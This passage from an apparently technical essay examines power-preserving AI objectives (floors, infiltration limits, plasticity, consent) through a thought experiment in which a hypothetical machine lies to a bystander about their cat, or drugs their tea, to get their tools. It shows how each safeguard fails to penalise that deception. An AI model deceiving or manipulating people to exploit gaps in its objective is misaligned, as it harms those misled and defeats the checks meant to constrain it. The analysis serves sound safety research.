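Suppose the machine has no drug and instead falsely tells the bystander that their cat is safe at a vet's. The relieved bystander concentrates as well as they would have with the drug and lends the user the same tools. If the bystander does not learn the truth during the period the scores cover, the user again has 4 bits and the bystander 3.

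The lie therefore gets the same scores in the table as the drug, but its infiltration is zero because it reaches the bystander through their hearing, so a machine with both a floor and an infiltration limit would tell the lie.

Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour would catch some lies. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the user will return a favour, but convinces the bystander that the chance is 90 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions is 2.54 bits. If the designer multiplied this by a weight above about 0.4 and subtracted the result from the aggregate, the lie would score lower than making new tools. But the penalty would not apply to the lie about the cat, which isn't about how any person will behave.

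Klassen and colleagues' method can't penalise false beliefs directly, and they list adding a model of beliefs as a research challenge. They also note that a machine can mislead people without saying anything false. People may draw the wrong conclusion from its actions, or it may secretly change the world so that a true belief becomes false.

A rule against false statements would also miss some harmful true ones. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, Bob believes that a shopping mall is closed but would be safe to visit if it were open. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that it is open, so he goes and catches an infection. A rule against leaving people ignorant would forbid too much, including surprise birthday parties.

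Another approach is to limit how much the machine can influence people through their senses. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. In its simplest form, this is the directed information from observations O to actions A:

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

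At each step, the formula measures how much the agent's past observations help predict its next action, beyond what its earlier actions already predict. It therefore includes influence through perceptions, which infiltration leaves out. If the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to report that the cat is safe, and the bystander lends the tools only after hearing that report, the report adds 1 bit of plasticity.

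But measured plasticity is the same whether the report is true or false. A strict limit on plasticity would stop the machine from passing on real news about the cat or warning the bystander about a fire. Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and argue that a system whose observations can't affect its behaviour is probably not an agent. A person therefore needs some plasticity to make informed decisions.

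The designer could instead mark the bystander's beliefs as delicate. The machine would then gain nothing by lying, but it would also gain nothing by telling the bystander that someone really had found the cat. To distinguish these cases, the objective would need to test something that neither power nor infiltration measures: whether the machine's words leave the person with a more accurate understanding of what matters to their decision.

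### What the machine would have to know

Each addition requires different information about the people involved.

| Addition | What the machine must know about each person |
|---|---|
| No credit for gains | Their power at the start and after each possible action |
| A floor | The same, and how large a loss is acceptable |
| Measuring from decisions | How they would pursue each goal, including their habits, mistakes and beliefs |
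| An infiltration limit | What is inside their boundary, and what counts as perception |
| Release by consent | Whether they understood the question, were free to refuse, and what their answer covers |

The objective must first specify whose options the floor protects. If it leaves out the bystander, the machine takes their tools.

Extending the objective to everything that might matter would not solve the problem. The 2021 version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' paper extended consideration to "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways". A designer could write a value function for a river, and a cap on gains would then work. But a river makes no choices for a floor to protect, and it can't consent. Animals are a harder case, because they do make choices. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mention that an agent might build a fence to keep a deer from eating garden vegetables,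 but the agent could not build it if the deer had its own floor.

Dalrymple suggests using boundaries to identify the people in the machine's model of the world, so that they count as players in a cooperative game even if the machine could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. Lakin proposes finding the boundaries by causal discovery, which uses data to work out what influences what. He reports that a researcher in the field thought this might be possible in the real world.

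Even accurate data about influence would not determine what belongs inside a boundary. Klassen and colleagues give the example of someone changing your password so that you no longer know how to get into your account. This is an intrusion if the account counts as part of you. If it counts as part of your surroundings, you have only lost some options, and the machine may change the password as long as you stay above your floor.

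To recognise valid consent, the machine also needs information about how the person came to give it. A bystander who has already drunk the drugged tea may readily agree to a second cup. That answer follows from their present state of mind, so a machine that checked only the moment of agreement would detect no problem.
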